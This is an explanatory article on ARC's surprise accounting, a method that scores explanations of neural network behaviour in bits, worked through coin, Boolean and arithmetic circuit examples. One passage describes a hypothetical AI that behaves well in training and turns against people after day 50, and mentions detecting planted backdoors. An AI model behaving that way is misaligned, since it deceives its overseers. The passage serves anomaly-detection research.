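# Surprise accounting: scoring explanations of neural networks in bits

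## What surprise accounting proposes, and the ideas it rests on

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure repeatedly adjusts until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the finished program, nobody knows at the outset why it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of such networks to find out, and they describe what they find, for example that certain neurons respond to curves or that a group of neurons keeps a running maximum. Surprise accounting is meant to determine when such a description counts as a good explanation.

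Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The explanation "It has learned the subject" is short, but it wouldn't help anyone predict a single answer. A list of all 1,000 questions with their answers would predict every answer, but it only repeats the behaviour that needed explaining. Most people would prefer something between the two, a description of a procedure in the weights that gives the right answer nearly every time. That preference doesn't establish how much better the description is, or whether it would still be better than the list if it ran to fifty pages.

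In June 2024, Jacob Hilton proposed a way to settle such questions in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to make sure AI systems behave safely. He proposed adding how surprising the content of an explanation is to how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation. Both are measured in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. Statisticians have used a closely related sum since the 1970s.

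### Surprise as a number of bits

In information theory, the surprise of an event is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

The surprise of an event, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so heads carries 1 bit of surprise. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/1,024 and carry 10 bits. An event that is certain to happen carries none. If a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails 3.3. Because of the logarithm, surprise accounting can add the surprises of independent events to get their total surprise.

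Surprise is also a code length, as Peter Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. For any probability distribution, there is a code that writes an outcome of probability P as a string of about −log₂ P binary digits, so likely outcomes get short strings and unlikely ones get long strings. Every code in turn implies a distribution. An event with ten bits of surprise therefore takes about ten binary digits to report in the matching code.

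No code can shorten most strings by much. Of all binary strings of a given length, at most one in 2^k can be shortened by more than k digits, so the chance of shortening a run of fair coin flips by more than 20 digits is below one in a million. Anyone who shortens a long string substantially has therefore found a regularity in it, provided, as Grünwald stresses, that they fixed the code before seeing the data. Someone who has already seen the data can always invent a code that shortens that particular string to a single "1".

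### Two-part codes and the price of a hypothesis

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned this link between regularity and compression into a rule for choosing among hypotheses, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Its simplest form uses a two-part code. To send someone a data set D, first send a hypothesis H, then send D in the code that suits H. The whole message has length

L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H)

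and MDL prefers the hypothesis that makes it shortest. Curve fitting is the textbook case. A straight line through a scatter of points takes few bits to describe and leaves large errors to report. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients fill the message. The minimum usually falls on a curve of modest degree that misses the points by a little.

L(D|H) follows directly from the probabilities. L(H) takes more thought when the hypothesis contains a number that someone has fitted to the data. Take 100 flips of a coin, 90 of them heads, and the hypothesis that the coin has some fixed bias. The observed share of heads could have been any of 101 values, and naming one of them takes 6.7 bits. That is more precision than the data deserve, since 100 flips pin down a bias only to within several percentage points. About √100 = 10 distinguishable settings are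 enough, and choosing among ten takes 3.3 bits. The same reasoning gives each fitted parameter a price of about half of log₂ n, where n is the number of data points. With k parameters, and leaving aside a small constant, the total is

−log₂ P(D | best fit) + (k/2) log₂ n

Apart from a change of units, this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for comparing statistical models. Textbooks write it as k ln n − 2 ln(maximum likelihood).

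The fair-coin hypothesis has no fitted parameter and assigns 1 bit of surprise to each of the 100 flips, for a total of 100 bits. With a fitted bias of 90%, the surprise is 90 × 0.152 = 13.7 bits for the heads and 10 × 3.32 = 33.2 bits for the tails, or 46.9 bits together. Specifying the parameter adds 3.3 bits, which brings the total to 50.2. The table also includes two more elaborate hypotheses.

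| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One fitted bias (90%) | 3.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 |
| Separate biases for odd and even flips (92% and 88%) | 6.6 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Full transcript of the flips | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The separate biases fit slightly better, as an extra parameter always allows, but they save only 0.3 bits on the flips, and the second bias takes 3.3 bits to specify. If the odd flips had all been heads and 80% of the even flips had been heads, the extra parameter would have been worth including, because it would have reduced the bits for the flips to 36.1 and the total to 42.7.

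The weak spot is L(H) because, as Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a long one under another, so a careless choice of code makes the procedure arbitrary. Later versions of MDL replace the description of a single hypothesis with a measure of how many different data patterns a family of hypotheses could fit. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys these versions. Surprise accounting stays close to the two-part form and inherits its difficulty, because the number of bits assigned to a fact depends on the alternatives one had in mind. It uses the total to grade explanations of an existing model, whereas MDL uses it to select a model for some data.

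### Explanations that stop short of proof

The strictest explanation of a network's behaviour would be a formal proof that the network must behave that way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who wrote such proofs for a small network. In that work, the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound correspond roughly to the two kinds of surprise. But ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must bound the worst-case error from every possible interaction between the network's parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour, and the looseness of these bounds accumulates.

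It is generally hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians expect the digits of π to be evenly spread, but a proof seems out of reach. They would still estimate that one digit in ten is 0, because nobody has given a reason why it should be more or less common. ARC calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation. It is a best guess that assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they find strong connections in an image network from an early curve-detecting neuron to a later one, they conclude that the early neuron drives the later one. They assume that no "anti-curve" neuron cancels the effect unless someone finds one.

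Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to say what the default consists of. If one knows nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, one should estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

The leading example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability roughly 1/(ln N)², which is about one in 100 for numbers just above 10,000. We would then expect around one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

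The same reasoning gives the same figure for pairs x and x + 1, where it is badly wrong because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Noticing this relation overturns the estimate without any further counting of primes. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%, but until someone has a proof, another relation could still turn up. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of error. The first is chance, since there may be no twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, or three of them, and the one-in-100 figure allows for this. The second, which the figure does not cover, is that somebody may notice a new relation between the two events. A heuristic explanation is always open to revision in this way. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure, whereas a proof would have to exclude every possible structure.

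Heuristic explanation also differs from testing. One can run a network on many random inputs and count how often something happens, but the count doesn't explain why it happens. Counting also fails for rare events, since telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. A heuristic estimate works from the structure of the system. If an output requires k apparently unrelated conditions to hold, each with even odds, the estimate is 2⁻ᵏ. If analysis then shows that two of the conditions nearly always agree, the estimate about doubles, and the surprise of seeing that output falls by about one bit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later came to prefer the term "mechanistic estimate" for the resulting number. *AlgZoo*, an ARC post from January 2026, gives a crude example: before any analysis, one can estimate that a network choosing among ten numbers will be right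 10% of the time.

Nobody has yet turned this kind of reasoning into a formal system. Christiano and colleagues compare what such a system would look like to a proof checker. A proof checker either accepts a proof or leaves the statement undecided, whereas a "heuristic estimator" would take a statement and any collection of arguments and always return a best guess. They list six properties that a sensible estimator should have, such as giving the same answer when someone repeats or reorders the arguments, and they know of no estimator that has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

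Checking that the steps of a heuristic explanation are valid is not enough to grade it, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can usually do so using only valid steps.

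### The formula and its two charges

The grade that ARC proposed is a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts how often the explanation just "worked out" for no apparent reason. Each fact about the network that the explanation relies on, and that could have been otherwise, adds its own surprise to the total. A yes-or-no fact with even odds adds 1 bit, and the fact that two weights agree to within one part in 1,024 adds about 10 bits. Anything that follows by deduction from facts already counted adds nothing. Rewriting the network in an equivalent form also adds nothing, because that would have worked whatever the weights were.

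The surprise given the explanation, or residual surprise, measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who knows the explanation and otherwise assumes no structure. With no explanation, the network from the beginning of this section, which answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, has a total surprise of 1,000 bits. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it takes 60 bits to specify a procedure in its weights, and that someone who knows the procedure expects the correct answer to each question with 99% confidence. The residual surprise is then 1,000 × log₂(1/0.99), or 14.5 bits, and the total is 74.5 bits.

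The explanation "It has learned the subject" contains no fact about the weights, so it adds no bits and leaves the full 1,000 unexplained. Restating it precisely as "all the answers are correct" doesn't help, because that assumes the fact to be explained and adds 1,000 bits of its own. The list of questions and answers also totals 1,000 bits, all of them in its content. The fifty-page description beats the list only if the facts in it that could have been otherwise total less than 1,000 bits, and its pages of deduction add nothing to that total.

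A network may have memorised unrelated facts, in which case there may be no procedure to find. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. By contrast, in the proposal's worked example, a small logic circuit, pointing out structure reduces the total from 256 bits to 23.

### When an explanation is finished

A lower total surprise is better, and how low it should be depends on how hard someone searched for the network. If someone draws 1,024 networks at random and keeps the one that performs best, the selection amounts to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization. This search can easily find a behaviour that each network had a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing, but it would find one with a chance of 2⁻³⁰ only about once in a million tries. So if the best available explanation of the chosen network still has a total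 surprise of 30 bits, the selection leaves about 20 bits unexplained, and the explanation has very probably missed something. If the total is 10 bits, the selection accounts for all of it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines "full understanding" as an estimate with as few bits of total surprise as the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. ARC uses this as a stopping rule, because at that point there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Full understanding does not require a residual of zero. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs are meant to look random, the best one can do is probably to treat them as random.

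For real networks, the benchmark is hard to determine. Training adjusts weights gradually instead of sampling candidates at random, so there is no obvious number of alternatives to count. The size of the weights gives an upper bound, since a network with 100 weights of 32 bits each cannot have absorbed more than 3,200 bits of optimization. The true figure may be far smaller, so a 2,000-bit explanation could look good against the bound and still be poor. The benchmark also assumes that a matching explanation exists. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* states this assumption as a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Because "heuristic argument" has no accepted definition, the principle is a guiding belief and not yet a theorem.

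### What ARC wanted the score for

Before it had a way to score explanations, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for a notion of explanation weaker than proof, and it acknowledged in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that it lacked an adequate one. ARC wanted to use explanations to notice when an AI system does something for a new reason. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan. A system checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and turns against people from then on, but its training covers only the first 40 days. An honest explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always comes out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation no longer applies, and an alarm can go off before anyone has worked out what the system is about to do.

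An automatic search could look for explanations like this in a large network, using the score in bits as its objective. ARC sketched such a search in the 2024 post. It would start from a generic explanation with many free parameters, perhaps a statistical model of the network's internal activations, similar in spirit to the sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers use to break activations into simpler components. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the networks themselves, would then adjust these parameters to minimize the total surprise. ARC expected to have to run this search alongside the network's training, to account for how the network developed, including any backdoor someone had planted in it. The finished explanation could then be used to check heuristically that the network has some desired property, to detect anomalies like the one on day 50, or to find out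 what a model knows but does not report, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge.

ARC said that the sketch left out many details about how and why it might work. In January 2026 it still used surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understood a network, but for practical purposes it had shifted its focus to a simpler test of how close an estimate comes to the true figure for a given amount of computing, and whether it can do as well as random sampling.

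## A Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tried surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit small enough to check by hand. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns several inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, into one output. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one input is TRUE, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE.

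ARC's circuit has two halves with the same layout, and each half takes the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the four results, and one gate combines those two. A final gate joins the halves. Each of the 15 gates is AND or OR, and any of the 30 wires leading into them may carry a NOT gate. The arrangement looks random, yet the output is TRUE for every input anyone tries.

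### The final gate

Eight inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit would give even odds to TRUE on each, and 256 TRUEs in a row then have a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The empty explanation relies on no facts, so its own surprise is zero:

0 + 256 = 256 bits

A proof that simply tried every case would also need 256 checks.

The simplest thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR. If its two inputs are each TRUE half the time and have nothing to do with each other, both are FALSE one time in four, so the gate outputs TRUE 75% of the time. Each observed TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. The gate could equally well have been an AND, so noticing it adds 1 bit:

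1 + 256 × 0.415 = 107.25 bits

This one fact removes almost 149 bits of surprise. It still explains the circuit poorly, because someone relying on it would expect 64 of the 256 outputs to be FALSE.

The 75% comes from presuming that the circuit's two halves are independent, but they use the same eight inputs. Christiano and colleagues show a similar error in a circuit with three inputs. Working gate by gate and treating the inputs to every gate as independent, they estimated that the output is TRUE 30/64, or 47%, of the time. The true figure is 25%. The estimate is too high because two AND gates in the middle of that circuit share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would. In ARC's circuit, the halves share all their inputs, and the dependence makes the estimate too low.

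### The pattern of NOT gates

Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the same position in the bottom half. In all eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire carries a NOT gate. In the later pairs, either both wires carry one or neither does. There are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs, counting the two wires that lead into the final gate as a pair. Each pair had a 50% chance of fitting the pattern, so the pattern adds 15 bits to the 1 bit for the final gate.

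To work out how much it explains, we can write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. For two wires that are each TRUE half the time, the correlation is the average of their product. Counterparts on the first layer of wires are always opposite, so their correlation is −1. These wires lead into a pair of gates, one in each half. The explanation doesn't yet include a pattern in the gate types, so each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. If one is AND and the other OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs agree half the time and the average product is 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the correlation on the next layer of wires is −0.5.

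It halves again at every layer. ARC gives a rough reason for this and leaves the precise argument as an exercise, which takes only a few lines. A gate with inputs a and b has the output

(a + b + s(1 − ab)) / 2

where s is +1 for an OR gate and −1 for an AND gate. Multiply this by the output of the counterpart gate, which has inputs a′ and b′ and type s′, and take the average. The types are independent and each is as likely to be +1 as −1, so every term with s or s′ in it averages to zero. So do ab′ and ba′, because a and b come from different inputs of the circuit. What is left is a quarter of the average of aa′ + bb′, which is half the correlation of the wires going in. A NOT gate on both counterparts doesn't change their product. The correlations are therefore −1, −0.5, −0.25 and, on the two wires into the final gate, −0.125.

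Two evenly balanced values with a correlation of −0.125 are both FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875. The final OR gate therefore outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, and each TRUE carries 0.356 bits:

16 + 256 × 0.356 = 107.17 bits

The pattern adds 15 bits and removes 15.08. By this measure it has barely paid for itself.

### The pattern of AND and OR gates

The remaining pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the other way round. There are seven such pairs, which add 7 bits. With both patterns in hand, every correlation in the calculation becomes −1. De Morgan's laws give the reason: NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and likewise with AND and OR exchanged. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, and any statement joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE. Nothing about the output remains surprising:

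23 + 0 = 23 bits

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Residual surprise | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR and the patterns of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation in the last row is also a proof, and the other three are not.

ARC gives only these four totals, but the same formula can score steps in between. Suppose someone already has the pattern of NOT gates and then notices the pattern of AND and OR gates one layer at a time, starting from the inputs. The total is 96.7 bits after the first four pairs and 71.3 after six. The seventh pair adds one bit of explanation but lowers the total by 48 bits, to 23. If they instead notice the AND and OR gates before the NOT gates, the total rises from 107.25 to 114.25. The explanation is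 7 bits longer, but the surprise doesn't fall, because the two halves remain uncorrelated while the NOT gates are unknown. A researcher who kept only findings that immediately lowered the total would discard this pattern, even though it is needed to reach 23 bits.

### What the 23 bits measure

The figure of 23 assumes a reference class, the set of circuits that could have appeared instead of this one. Here it contains every circuit with the same layout, where each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. The 15 gates and 30 wires give 45 binary choices, so the class contains 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) circuits.

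The full pattern leaves 22 choices free: the seven gates of the top half and one wire from each of the 15 pairs. It determines the other 23, which are the final gate, the seven gates of the bottom half and the remaining wire in each pair. So 2²² circuits (about 4.2 million) fit the pattern, or 1/2²³ of the reference class. The surprise of the explanation is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction, which is 23 bits.

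Hilton disclosed how he had built the circuit. He chose AND or OR at random for the seven gates of the top half, and a NOT gate or none for each of the 14 wires leading into them. He then copied this half, negated the copy with De Morgan's laws, and joined the two with an OR gate. He made 21 random choices in all. The pattern allows one more because it also covers circuits with a NOT gate on both wires into the final gate. Relative to the reference class, his procedure used 45 − 21 = 24 bits of optimization. The explanation has a total surprise of 23 bits, which meets ARC's stopping rule. Hilton concluded that the circuit held no further structure to exploit, unless his construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern had arisen by chance.

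The construction is redundant, although ARC's post does not discuss this. The output would still always be TRUE if some pairs consisted of two gates of the same type. For example, two AND gates with identical inputs always agree, and a single NOT gate further along makes them opposites. The conclusion depends on a looser rule that the inputs to a pair must be opposite if its gates are of different types and identical if they are of the same type. Each of the 14 pairs of wires leading into the two halves has a 50% chance of satisfying this rule, which gives 14 bits. Requiring the two wires into the final gate to be opposites adds 1 bit, and requiring that gate to be an OR adds another. The total is 16 bits with no residual surprise, 7 bits fewer than ARC's best explanation.

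Hilton's procedure selected for more than an output that is always TRUE. Of its 24 bits of optimization, 16 make the output TRUE, 7 make every pair of gates differ, and 1 keeps NOT gates off the last two wires. So a total surprise roughly equal to the bits of optimization is weaker evidence that an explanation is complete than it might seem, at least when the optimization selected for more than the behaviour being explained.

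### How much the answer depends on the number of observations

ARC charges for all 256 outputs. Someone who had observed only N of them would have less behaviour to explain, and the totals would be

- N bits with no explanation
- 1 + 0.415N bits with the final OR gate
- 16 + 0.356N bits with the pattern of NOT gates added
- 23 bits with the patterns of all gates.

The table below is a calculation from these formulas. Only its last row appears in ARC's post.

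| Inputs observed | No explanation | Final OR gate | Final OR and NOT gates | All gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 7.6 | 21.7 | 23 |
| 32 | 32 | 14.3 | 27.4 | 23 |
| 64 | 64 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 23 |
| 128 | 128 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 23 |
| 256 | 256 | 107.25 | 107.17 | 23 |

The full pattern takes 22 more bits to specify than the final OR gate and saves 0.415 bits per input, so it breaks even at 22/0.415, or about 53 inputs. With fewer inputs, the OR gate alone has the lower total. The pattern of NOT gates has a lower total than the OR gate only above about 255 inputs, where the full pattern's total is lower still, so the NOT gate pattern alone is never the best of the four. It is useful because it makes the pattern of AND and OR gates useful.

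Here the trade-off from the coin example can favour the explanation that makes worse predictions. After 40 inputs, the OR gate has a total surprise of 17.6 bits, against 23 for the full pattern. But someone relying on the OR gate would expect about 54 FALSE outputs among the remaining 216 inputs, and there are none. The full pattern proves that there are none, even if nobody has run the circuit, so a researcher who can read the wiring has no reason to discard the proof because few inputs have been observed. Total surprise depends on which behaviour someone chooses to count, and in this small example that choice determines which explanation scores better.

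### Why minimum description length would replace the circuit

A reader of ARC's post asked how surprise accounting differs from MDL. Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea, but that MDL would select a much simpler circuit. The data here would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The best model is then a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the model has to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, "x₁ OR (NOT x₁)" is enough.

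That is a much better summary of the data than a circuit of 15 gates, but it doesn't explain the circuit itself, which is what surprise accounting has to do. Researchers who study a trained neural network are in the same position. They already know what it does on the inputs they have tried, and a simpler program that does the same would not show them how the network does it or whether it will keep doing it on new inputs.

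One could also apply MDL to the wiring, treating the 45 choices as the data. Writing them out takes 45 bits, but someone who knows the full pattern can write 22 and let the reader fill in the rest, saving 23 bits. Surprise accounting instead adds those 23 bits to the explanation's total, because the pattern is a coincidence that the explanation relies on. A regularity is worth including only if it makes the outputs less surprising. If the gates of the top half happened to alternate between AND and OR, that would help compress the wiring, but it would add bits to an explanation of the output and remove none.

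### Are 256 outputs 256 separate surprises?

ARC calculates residual surprise by multiplying the surprise of one TRUE by 256, which treats the outputs for different inputs as independent even though the same gates produce all of them. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that if one splits a claim about all cases into separate claims and multiplies their probabilities, almost any claim about all cases starts out with a probability of about zero, which they call a very bad estimate.

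About 4.9% of the circuits in ARC's reference class always output TRUE, so this behavior has a surprise of 4.3 bits for a circuit drawn at random from the class. Treating the outputs as independent gives 256 bits instead. The 4.9% figure comes from a calculation that is not in ARC's post. For each pair of counterpart wires, the calculation lists which of the four combinations of TRUE and FALSE can occur, and it carries the probability of each possible list forward from one layer to the next. The output is always TRUE when the final gate is an OR and its two inputs can never both be FALSE.

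The same thing happens in random formulas of any size. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (2014) proves that the share of random AND/OR formulas that are always TRUE stays above a fixed positive bound, however long the formulas become. *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions* (2013) shows that, as the formulas grow longer, almost all of the always-TRUE ones are "simple tautologies", which have the form "x OR (NOT x) OR anything else".

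Simple tautologies also occur in ARC's reference class. For a given input to produce one, three gates on its path through each half must have the right type (6 bits), the two halves must come out TRUE for opposite settings of that input (1 bit), and the final gate must be an OR (1 bit). That comes to 8 bits, or 11 if the explanation must also specify which of the eight inputs it is. Such circuits make up about 2% of the class. Hilton's circuit is not one of them, because no single input determines the output of either half in the way this requires. If a randomly drawn circuit always outputs TRUE, the reason is almost certainly something other than the De Morgan pattern.

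This is a problem for the formula. The 4.9% is deduced from the reference class and uses no fact about Hilton's circuit, so by ARC's rules it adds no surprise. Someone could then offer "circuits of this kind are often constant" as the explanation. Its total would be 0 + 4.3 bits, far lower than the De Morgan pattern's, even though it explains almost nothing about why this circuit always outputs TRUE.

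Like a count of outputs on random inputs, the 4.9% figure doesn't show why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. It averages over every way in which a circuit of this layout could be constant. Christiano and colleagues point out that a deliberately scrambled version of the circuit could give the same count, whereas a short proof shows what in the circuit is responsible and how one could change the circuit without losing the behaviour. The De Morgan pattern meets that standard because anyone who knows it can swap a gate in the top half, provided they also swap its counterpart.

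*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC and came away unconvinced by its agenda, later argued for drawing the line here. The essay starts from the guess that a random circuit has a given property about as often as a random function does. This guess can be far too low for properties that must hold on every input, and the essay proposes that a good explanation corrects it by describing a narrower family of circuits in which the property is likely. For instance, if a circuit's last output bit depends on only three input bits, that bit can be only one of 2⁸ = 256 functions, so the chance that it is always 0 is one in 256. On this view, the De Morgan pattern describes a family of 4.2 million circuits whose output is always TRUE. A comment on the essay adds that the same property can hold for several reasons, and that averaging over all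 the circuits that have it mixes those reasons together.

One reason to start from independent outputs is that it stops a class average from passing as an explanation. But the two terms of the sum then make different assumptions about randomness. The surprise of the explanation assumes circuits with random gates, while the residual surprise assumes outputs that share no gates.

### What one bit pays for

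Some readers objected that the first step was scored too low. Noticing that a particular gate is an OR means noticing which gate it is as well as its type, and picking out one of 15 gates takes log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits. Adding these bits would raise the total for the final OR gate to 111.2 and the total for the full pattern to 26.9. The number of bits for the type also depends on which types were possible and how likely each was. If the gates could also have been XOR gates, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, and all three types were equally likely, finding an OR would take 1.6 bits. If nine gates in ten were ANDs and the rest were ORs, it would take 3.3.

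Hilton conceded that the figure of 1 bit reflects a somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only AND and OR gates, and said this arbitrariness is an obstacle to formalizing heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. Another reader suggested counting the bits needed to specify the list of permitted gates once per circuit instead of at every gate, but someone would still have to decide how likely each list was.

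In this example the corrections are a few bits out of 256, and adding 3.9 bits to every explanation that mentions the final gate leaves their order unchanged. A different reference class can distort the scores far more. If it contained only circuits built by Hilton's own recipe, the De Morgan pattern would hold in every member, so noticing it would add no bits and the total surprise would be zero. That reference class is sensible for someone who watched him build the circuit, but for someone who doesn't know how it was built, it assumes the pattern that needs explaining.

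ARC's wording also drew a complaint. ARC had described the surprise of an explanation as the number of times it "worked out" for no apparent reason, which could easily mean the number of inputs on which it worked. A plainer version is the number of things that must be true of the circuit for the explanation to describe it. Hilton agreed that this was clearer here, but said he had chosen the original wording because some of those things may follow from facts already counted.

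This does not settle which reference class to use. The post uses only one, but Hilton wanted to allow explanations that use others, combine several, or rely on "subjective" classes without precise probabilities. He said in 2024 that ARC was preparing a paper on these questions and that the core issue remained unresolved. He also acknowledged that many of ARC's heuristic arguments, and the surprise accounting for them, were still somewhat ambiguous or informal.

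Fixing a distribution over problems in advance and judging every estimate by its average error over that distribution might remove the ambiguity. ARC researchers, including Hilton, tested this idea on two problems in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (October 2024). They called an estimator accurate if its errors averaged zero over the distribution and did not correlate with a chosen set of simple predictors.

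In one, they estimated the expected product of several random variables that follow a joint normal distribution. They proved that finding an accurate estimator that is a linear combination of given predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, a task for which no efficient method is known. In the other, they estimated the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Linear regression on three predictors gave an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned a negative number for a matrix with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural way of combining the same predictors avoided this error but was not accurate.

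The paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to succeed. The permanent poses the same difficulty as the 4.9% of circuits that are constant. An estimate can be right on average over a class and still be useless, or even impossible, for the member somebody wants to understand. Somebody therefore has to choose the reference class for surprise accounting by judgement, and counting coincidences against such a class is only one way to define an explanation's bits.

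## An arithmetic circuit and three ways to count an explanation's bits

Every fact about the Boolean circuit that an explanation relied on was a choice between two options, so its bits were easy to count once someone had chosen the reference class. A neural network adds and multiplies real numbers, and few facts about it are binary choices. An arithmetic circuit, which consists only of additions and multiplications, raises the same difficulty and is small enough to work through by hand.

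### Propagating means and covariances

Christiano and colleagues studied arithmetic circuits whose inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent standard normal variables, random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They wanted to estimate a circuit's average output without running it on samples. Their crudest method, mean propagation, goes through the circuit gate by gate and keeps only an estimated mean for each wire. At an addition it adds the two means, which introduces no error. At a multiplication it multiplies them, which assumes that the two wires are independent. This fails on z₁ × z₁, where the method gives 0 × 0 = 0 although the average of z₁² is 1.

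The missing quantity is the covariance. It is 0 for independent quantities and positive for quantities that tend to be high together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The mean of a product is always

mean(xy) = mean(x) · mean(y) + Cov(x, y)

Covariance propagation therefore keeps a covariance for every pair of wires as well as the means. For a sum x + y and any other wire w, the rule is exact:

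Cov(x + y, w) = Cov(x, w) + Cov(y, w)

For a product it is a guess:

Cov(xy, w) ≈ Cov(x, w) · mean(y) + Cov(y, w) · mean(x)

The true value depends on how three quantities vary together, but the method only records how pairs vary together. Its guess is right if the three are jointly normal, which is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to the known means and covariances. On small random circuits and shallow neural networks, Christiano and colleagues often found the method's estimates much more reasonable than those from mean propagation. They also say it is easy to construct circuits where the method does worse than no estimate at all.

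Keeping every covariance takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates. A faster, sparse version tracks only the pairs on a list that someone supplies, and sets every other covariance to 0. This list is the explanation, because it specifies which wires to treat as related.

Take a circuit with three inputs:

a = z₁ + z₂, b = z₁ + z₃, C = a × b

The true average of C is 1, but mean propagation gives 0. It leaves out the covariance of 1 between a and b, which tend to have the same sign because both contain z₁.

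Supplying the value Cov(a, b) = 1 is enough to correct the estimate. An estimator that has to calculate this covariance needs two pairs on its list, (z₁, a) and (a, b), because Cov(a, b) = Cov(a, z₁) + Cov(a, z₃) by the rule for sums. If (z₁, a) isn't listed, the estimator uses 0 for Cov(a, z₁) and arrives at 0 again. With both pairs listed, it gets the right answer, provided that it keeps the variance of every wire by default.

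### Description length, information gain and computational cost

Christiano and colleagues had a tentative answer to what such a list should cost two years before surprise accounting had a name. They considered a proof that checks every input one by one. Such a proof is valid, but each of its steps seems to work out by coincidence, so it is as surprising as the claim it proves. If every step counts as a surprise, the quality of an explanation π for a claim φ is

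log(estimated probability of φ given π) − length of π

They thought this exact form unreasonable, because some steps of an argument are coincidences and others are not, and length doesn't distinguish them. But they found it plausible that some similar bound holds. In their sketch, every true statement has an explanation whose length plus residual surprise is not much more than the statement's length, with an allowance for the length of any arguments against it.

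After ARC published surprise accounting, a researcher outside ARC proposed three measures in an online forum post and illustrated them with sparse covariance propagation.

- **Description length** is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, compared with an empty one. For a list of covariances, the post takes this to be the number of pairs on the list.
- **Information gain** is the improvement in predicting the values on the circuit's wires. If q is the distribution of wire values that treats all wires as independent, and p is the distribution that includes the listed covariances, the gain is the average of log₂(p(x)/q(x)) over the wire values x that actually occur.
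- **Computational cost** is the amount of arithmetic needed to turn the explanation into an estimate.

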